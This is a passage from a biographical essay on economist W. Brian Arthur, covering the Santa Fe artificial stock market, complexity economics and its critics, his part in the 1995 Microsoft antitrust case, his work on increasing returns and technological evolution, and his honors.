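| Excess kurtosis (how often extreme returns occur; 0 for a bell curve) | 0.013 | 0.343 |

The two versions also differed in two other learning settings, but the team found much the same results when it changed only the time between new rules.

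When traders revise their rules slowly, a trader with an unusual forecast tends to be wrong, because the other traders' forecasts set the price. Unusual rules can reinforce one another when revision is faster. If several traders happen to hold rules that predict a further rise after a rise, they buy when the price goes up, which pushes it up again and makes their rules look accurate. Busy and quiet periods also came in clusters, as they do in daily trading of IBM shares.

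So Sargent was right about slow learners. Even with faster learners, Arthur at first thought he had lost the bet, because the price looked so much like Lucas's. The bubbles showed up only when the team plotted the difference between the two prices. The effect was small. As the table shows, the spread of returns hardly changed and extreme returns became only slightly more common, whereas real daily share returns are usually much more extreme. The model produces several patterns found in real markets, but not at their real size.

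The team answered two objections in the paper. The first was that they had built technical trading into the model. They replied that they had built in only the possibility of it, and that the program slightly favoured rules with fewer conditions, so a useless condition would tend to disappear. The second was that a cleverer trader would exploit the patterns until they vanished. The team thought the traders in the model would discover any such method themselves. In an early trial, they also saved the rules of successful traders and put those traders back much later, when they did worse than average because the market had changed.

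Arthur and his colleagues say it is more realistic for investors to rethink their rules every 250 periods than every 1,000, but they also say that a period in the model need not match a trading day. Without a link to calendar time, nobody can tell from market data which learning speed is realistic.

### Complexity economics and its critics

For about ten years the approach had no name. Then an editor at *Science* phoned from London to ask what Arthur called it. Arthur said he didn't call it anything, but the editor insisted, and he settled on "complexity economics", a label he says "locked in". His *Science* article, which he lists as *Complexity and the Economy*, came out in April 1999.

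Complexity economics studies people who keep adjusting to outcomes they jointly create, without assuming equilibrium. The 1999 article treats equilibrium as a special case, which some markets reach while others keep changing. In *Foundations of Complexity Economics*, Arthur (2021) compares the approach with neoclassical economics, the standard theory he had learned at Berkeley. In the standard theory, people face a well-defined problem and solve it, and their behaviour is consistent with the outcome it produces. In complexity economics, they face a situation they do not fully understand, try things out and react to what happens. People inside the economy can also cause change by doing new things.

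Durlauf, who co-edited a 1997 volume with Arthur and Lane on the economy as a complex system, does not accept that complexity economics is a new kind of economics. Araújo, Abreu and Louçã (2023), in *The evolution of Complexity co-occurring keywords*, report that he sees complexity models as deviations from a baseline model of general equilibrium. They disagree with him, arguing that standard models cannot capture learning, conflict and differences in belief all at once.

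Arthur says on his Santa Fe Institute page that complexity economics is more than an extension of standard economics and does not consist of adding simulated people to standard models. This description does not fit the institute's stock market model very well. Arthur and colleagues call the model "neoclassical in structure" and change only how the traders form their forecasts. They also mention that Brock and Cars Hommes found similar price behaviour in a model simple enough to analyse with ordinary mathematics.

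Arthur has a better argument about what people can know. Today's share price depends on what traders expect the price to be tomorrow, and tomorrow's depends on what they will then expect for the day after. A trader who wants to deduce the price must therefore forecast other people's forecasts, and so on without end. If all traders think alike and know it, they need only one shared forecast. If they differ, even unlimited intelligence would not let them deduce the price. Arthur concludes that the theory has no rational answer to describe. But his own slow learners reached the standard equilibrium by trial and error, so his argument shows only that such traders cannot deduce the equilibrium.

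Arthur has not really solved the problem of testing the models. After his 2023 talk, Gordon Phillips asked how a modeller could limit the number of different people in a simulation if no equilibrium rules out the irrational ones. Arthur answered that computers can now handle millions of them, and that his traders were exploring rather than irrational. This addresses the computing but not how to choose among so many possible models. Thibault Schrepel then asked how to keep a simulation of competition law from going badly wrong. Arthur said he had no simple answer, but that he would keep the model fairly simple, rerun it under slightly different assumptions until he understood it, and then compare it with reality.

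Mainstream economists have been slow to take up the approach. In its history, the Santa Fe Institute says that agent-based modelling remained "on the fringes of economic scholarship" for decades. Moro notes that physicists have done most of the research on the Minority Game.

Publication counts show growth but are hard to interpret. Araújo and colleagues counted papers with "complexity" as a keyword in a group of fields that included economics, management, business and finance. They found 6.25 times as many in 2019–2023 as in 2000–2004, while the number of articles in the whole database grew 2.5 times. Some of these papers use the word in a different sense, such as how sophisticated a country's products are. Araújo and colleagues also cite a review of 1,302 articles on agent-based models in finance, which found that economists and physicists publish in separate journals and mostly cite work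 from their own field.

One sign of wider use is a 91-page survey of agent-based models by Robert Axtell and Farmer, which the *Journal of Economic Literature*, a leading mainstream journal, published in 2025. Mealy, Bednar and colleagues cite it in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the fourth volume in the series that began with the papers from the 1987 meeting. The volume came out in February 2026 and has 31 chapters in two books.

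According to *SFI Press launches "The Economy as an Evolving Complex System IV"* (2026), the Santa Fe Institute's announcement of its own book, central banks and other policymakers already use these models to forecast output in crises and manage housing bubbles. François Lafond, one of the book's editors, says that "for years it was all theory," but that researchers can now run a model of a labour market or supply chain and check it against what happened. One chapter, *Complexity and Paradigm Change in Economics*, still discusses how a new paradigm might be developed.

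## Technology, business and honors since the mid-1990s

Arthur's theory reached a federal court in January 1995. The US Justice Department had sued Microsoft the previous July over how it licensed its PC operating systems, MS-DOS and Windows, and had filed a proposed settlement the same day. Under one type of licence, a computer maker paid Microsoft for every machine it sold, even those with a rival's system installed. The settlement would ban such licences and limit others to one year, but Microsoft would keep the users it had already gained.

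A judge had to decide whether the settlement was in the public interest. Gary Reback, a lawyer at the Silicon Valley firm Wilson Sonsini, opposed it on behalf of some of Microsoft's competitors, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. Reback, Creighton and colleagues (1995) wrote in their brief, *Memorandum of Amici Curie in Opposition to Proposed Final Judgment*, that they had prepared the economic arguments "in extensive consultation" with Arthur and the Stanford economist Garth Saloner. But time was short and the lawyers took full responsibility for the contents, so it is hard to tell which points were Arthur's.

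In this job, Arthur helped oppose the government's settlement with Microsoft. He lists it in an older résumé, the Santa Fe Institute's *William Brian Arthur*, as "Dept of Justice vs. Microsoft case", which a reader might take to mean that he worked for the government.

### Increasing returns in court

The lawyers began with the growth in users of Microsoft's operating systems, from about 18 million in 1988 to about 120 million in 1994. According to the Justice Department, Microsoft had used unlawful licences throughout those years. Buyers want a system that runs many programs, and programmers write for the system with the most users. A company that wins a large lead illegally can therefore keep it after it starts obeying the law.

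Reback and colleagues also argued that Microsoft could use its lead in one market to win the next by announcing a product early so that customers would wait for it, selling it cheaply at first, or building it into Windows. They had found a Microsoft performance review in which a manager described announcing a programming product early to keep customers from buying a rival one from Borland. They also pointed out that WordPerfect and Lotus 1-2-3 had outsold Microsoft's word processor and spreadsheet in 1992, but Microsoft led both markets by 1994.

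Much of this reasoning came from other economists. The lawyers relied on papers by Saloner, Joseph Farrell and others for early announcements and low opening prices, and cited Arthur on lock-in and how hard it is to reverse. His model of competing technologies has no owners or prices, so they could not have used it to predict what an owner would do.

The lawyers also made a stronger claim about lock-in than his model supports. They wrote that there was every reason to expect buyers to lock in to the first product on a new platform, even an inferior one. In the coin-toss example with two equal products, the one that makes the first sale wins only 60 percent of the time. Its position is safe only once its lead is long enough.

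Microsoft had a lead in operating systems, and the lawyers predicted that it would go on to monopolize servers and online services unless the government stopped it. It never took over online services, but the government sued again in 1998, so the outcome does not settle whether the prediction was right.

Judge Stanley Sporkin refused to approve the settlement on 14 February 1995. In his *Memorandum Opinion*, he said he found Wilson Sonsini's submissions particularly helpful, but he drew his main economic argument from the government's expert, Kenneth Arrow, who had brought Arthur to Santa Fe. Arrow agreed that operating systems were an increasing-returns market and that the practices in the complaint had contributed to Microsoft's monopoly, but he thought the settlement would remove the artificial barriers to competition. Sporkin replied that if such a monopoly is so hard to dislodge, banning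 the practices that helped to build it will not restore competition. He called the settlement "too little, too late". Arthur and Arrow were thus on opposite sides of the case, though they agreed on how the market worked.

An appeals court overturned Sporkin's decision on 16 June. It held that a judge reviewing a settlement may not evaluate claims the government did not make, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court of Appeals Overturns District Court's Decision in Microsoft Case* (1995). The court also removed Sporkin from the case, as TidBITS's *Microsoft Antitrust Victory* reported. The settlement took effect on 21 August, according to the timeline in Baker's *Lessons from Microsoft* (2001).

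The appeals court ruled on the powers of judges and did not reject the economics. Williams (1998), writing for the same court in *United States v. Microsoft Corp*, recalled that the 1995 decision had discussed two features of software that made monopoly more likely. One was increasing returns to scale, by which the court meant that extra copies cost almost nothing to make. The other was network effects, which make a program more useful as more people use it. Arthur's term "increasing returns" covers both.

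The 1998 lawsuit accused Microsoft of illegally protecting its monopoly against the Netscape browser. Baker reports that the government's economist, Franklin Fisher, told the court that network effects are not anticompetitive in themselves but make anticompetitive conduct more likely to entrench a monopoly. A judge ordered Microsoft's break-up in 2000. The next year an appeals court threw out that order but upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly. Arthur lists consulting work on the case only for 1994 and 1995.

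Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who had already questioned the evidence for lock-in, objected to its use against Microsoft. In *Dismal Science Fictions*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, they argued that these theories leave out important elements of real markets. Arthur responded to libertarian critics in *An Interview with W. Brian Arthur*, published in strategy+business. He said he admired markets and had never claimed they don't work, only that the invisible hand is "a little bit arthritic".

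He also said he was "not too concerned" about lock-in, partly because it lasts only until the next wave of technology. His example was Digital, which dominated minicomputers for ten years until workstations and personal computers overtook it. The lawyers had cited his book for a much stronger claim, that it would take "truly massive forces" to restore competition. A new technology may be such a force, but a judge who expects a new technology to arrive has less reason to intervene.

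Arthur had changed his emphasis too. He had once stressed how inefficient the QWERTY keyboard was, but now he said it did not matter to him whether the winner was slightly better or worse than its rival. He emphasized instead that these markets are unstable and that one product tends to dominate them for a time. This claim is easier to defend because it doesn't require proof that the losing product would have been better.

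### The *Harvard Business Review* article

Arthur presented the theory to managers in *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* (1996), published in the *Harvard Business Review*. He had sent a draft to his friend, the novelist Cormac McCarthy, who spent four days with him in Santa Fe taking the sentences apart and deleting every comma he could find. When Arthur's editor heard and phoned in a slight panic, he told her that the article now began with two men on horseback in Texas who go off and discover increasing returns. Arthur told the story to the magazine *Fast Company*, and the blog post *Cormac McCarthy's contribution to the theory of increasing returns* (2016) quotes it.

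Arthur argued that business had split into two worlds. Producers of bulk goods such as lumber still face diminishing returns, but high-tech companies mostly face increasing returns.

The first reason is cost. The Wilson Quarterly's *Diminished to Death*, a summary of the article, puts the cost of the first copy of Windows at $50 million and of each later copy at $3. At those figures, the average cost per copy is $53 for a million copies and $3.50 for 100 million. The second reason is network effects, and the third is habit, which Arthur calls "groove-in". He told strategy+business that he used Microsoft Word and did not want to give up the tricks he had learned, even if a better program existed.

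He compared competition in these markets to American presidential primaries, where an early win brings money and attention that help a candidate win the next one. A company with an excellent product at the right price can still lose if it is slow to gain users. Sun Microsystems gave away its programming language Java and formed a consortium to put up $100 million for software written in it. Arthur advised governments not to punish a company for winning a market, but also not to let it use that position to get a head start in the next one. This is close to what the lawyers had argued against Microsoft.

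His favourite story about luck is less reliable, and its small errors matter because his theory is about small events. In 1980 IBM needed an operating system for its first personal computer and approached Gary Kildall. In Arthur's version, Kildall was a few minutes late and IBM disliked the terms, and then Bill Gates's mother recommended her son to IBM people she knew from the board of the Red Cross. She actually knew IBM's chairman from the board of United Way, another charity. Kildall's company was in California, but Arthur puts it in Albuquerque, where Microsoft started.

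The best-known evidence of Arthur's influence in Silicon Valley comes from his own website, where he quotes Eric Schmidt, then Sun's chief technology officer, as saying "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas". Schmidt cannot have meant the 1996 article, because Sun launched Java in 1995, but Arthur had explained the theory to a general audience in *Scientific American* in 1990.

*Fast Company* marked the article's twentieth anniversary with a piece called *A Short History of the Most Important Theory in Tech*. On *Network Effects, Origin Stories, and the Evolution of Tech*, a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z, the host told Arthur that his work had "driven so much, or described so much" of what happens in technology. It is hard to tell whether his work drove these events or described them, because founders who rushed to gain users may have read Arthur or simply watched Microsoft.

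### Where new technologies come from

In the same older résumé, Arthur says he is writing a book called *Technology and the Modern Economy*, about how technology has changed competition and business. The book he published in 2009, *The Nature of Technology*, deals with the earlier question of where technologies come from.

By then or soon afterwards, he was a visiting researcher in the Intelligent Systems Lab at PARC, Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto. Xerox donated PARC to SRI International, a non-profit research institute, in 2023. Arthur's own page now lists him at SRI. His Santa Fe Institute profile mentions PARC in the text but gives SRI as his home institution.

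Arthur's main claim in the book is that people make new technologies by combining existing ones. Each part of a machine is itself a technology with parts of its own, and a successful combination can become part of another technology. Radar, for example, combined radio transmitters, receivers and display screens that engineers already had.

Combination alone does not explain where the first parts came from, so Arthur adds that every technology puts some natural effect to use. Radar relies on metal objects reflecting radio waves, and a quartz watch on the steady vibration of a crystal. When scientists discover a new effect, engineers can build new basic parts from it. Better instruments then help scientists find further effects.

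Arthur contrasts this with Darwin's theory, in which new forms arise through the gradual selection of small variations. Small changes to a piston engine would never have turned it into a jet engine, which works on a different principle. Arthur accepts that variation and selection help improve a technology once it exists.

As with increasing returns, Arthur worked out a mechanism for an idea that others already had, in this case combination. Before the First World War, Joseph Schumpeter had described economic development as the carrying out of "new combinations", and in 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn argued that people invent more when they have more existing inventions to work with.

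He and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak had tested part of it on a computer. In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2006), they started with a single kind of part, the NAND gate, a logic circuit whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1. They also wrote a list of goals, from very simple circuits to one that adds two 8-bit numbers. At each step the program wired a few existing parts together at random. If the result met a goal better or more efficiently than any earlier circuit, the program kept it as a part for later circuits.

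Keeping useful parts makes larger circuits easier to build. A full adder, which adds two digits and a carry, takes nine NAND gates. Eight full adders in a chain make an 8-bit adder, so someone who already has the full adder needs only eight parts instead of having to wire 72 gates correctly from scratch.

In some runs the program produced an 8-bit adder within 250,000 steps. It could hardly have done so by trying complete circuits at random. The adder has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, so there are 65,536 possible input combinations and 512 possible outputs for each. That allows 512^65,536 different circuits, or about 10^177,554, if circuits that do the same thing count as one.

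When Arthur and Polak removed the intermediate goals, the program failed to produce the complicated circuits. They compared this to a 2003 experiment by the biologist Richard Lenski and colleagues, in which digital organisms evolved a complex function only if simpler ones also brought rewards. Arthur concluded that radar might not have appeared without an earlier demand for radio.

They also found that a better circuit could make an old one obsolete, along with any parts used only in the old one. Most of these collapses were small but a few were very large, a pattern they compared to avalanches on a sandpile.

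The experiment supports the claim that complex technologies need simpler ones as stepping stones. But Arthur and Polak chose the goals, and the simple ones happen to lead towards the adder. In a real economy nobody supplies a list of goals, and people often find uses for a device after they have built it. The simulation also has no natural effects to discover, so it tests only the half of the theory about combination.

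According to the summary on his Santa Fe Institute page, Arthur also argues that the economy emerges from its technologies and is more than a container for them. The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel has applied this to law and other institutions, which he says both shape technology and change in response to it. In *Being an Arthurian*, Schrepel (2023) aims to encourage other scholars to take up Arthur's interests and approach to science. Arthur returned to the subject in *Combinatorial Evolution*, the second chapter of the latest Santa Fe volume on the economy.

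### The second economy

In 2011 Arthur published *The Second Economy* in *McKinsey Quarterly*, the journal of the firm where he had his first job in business. He used the term for the digital processes that do business with one another with little or no human involvement. In one of his examples, airport check-in, a traveller puts a card into a machine and gets a boarding pass within seconds, while computers check the booking, the flight and the security lists. Arthur forecast that by about 2025 this second economy would be as large as the physical economy had been in 1995. He expected it to bring growth but perhaps not jobs, so that the main economic problem would shift from producing wealth to distributing it.

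He took this further in a 2017 sequel, *Where Is Technology Taking the Economy?* He argued that businesses could by then draw on intelligence outside their own staff, from sensors and learning algorithms. He calculated that if American households shared their total income equally, each would get about $73,000 a year. The country therefore produced enough for everyone, but people still depended on jobs to get their share.

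Between the two articles, American employers added about 15 million jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Part of this was recovery from the 2008 financial crisis, and the total does not show who received the gains from automation. But no general shortage of jobs had developed by 2017. Arthur's forecast about the size of the digital economy is harder to check because official statistics do not use his definition of it.

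In a later McKinsey interview, *Crossing the river by feeling the stones*, he told business leaders that they need resilience and the ability to adapt more than they used to. He also lectures on how AI will change the digital revolution and reorganize businesses.

### Honors

Arthur's main awards were mostly for his work on increasing returns.

| Year | Award | Awarding body | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
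| 1987 | Guggenheim Fellowship | John Simon Guggenheim Memorial Foundation | Increasing returns |
| 1990 | Schumpeter Prize | International Joseph A. Schumpeter Society | Increasing returns |
| 2008 | Lagrange Prize, first award | CRT Foundation, Turin | Complexity science |
| 2019 | Citation Laureate | Clarivate, owner of the Web of Science database | Increasing returns and network effects |

Arthur shared the Lagrange Prize with the mathematician Yakov Sinai. In 2019 Clarivate named him a Citation Laureate in economics, a title it gives each year to researchers whose heavily cited work could win a Nobel Prize. It also chose Søren Johansen and Katarina Juselius for their statistical methods, and Ariel Rubinstein for his theoretical models. None of the four won that year's Nobel Prize in economics.

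Arthur is also a Fellow of the Econometric Society, elected by its existing fellows. He received honorary doctorates in 2000 from the National University of Ireland in Galway and in 2009 from Lancaster, where he had taken his first master's degree.
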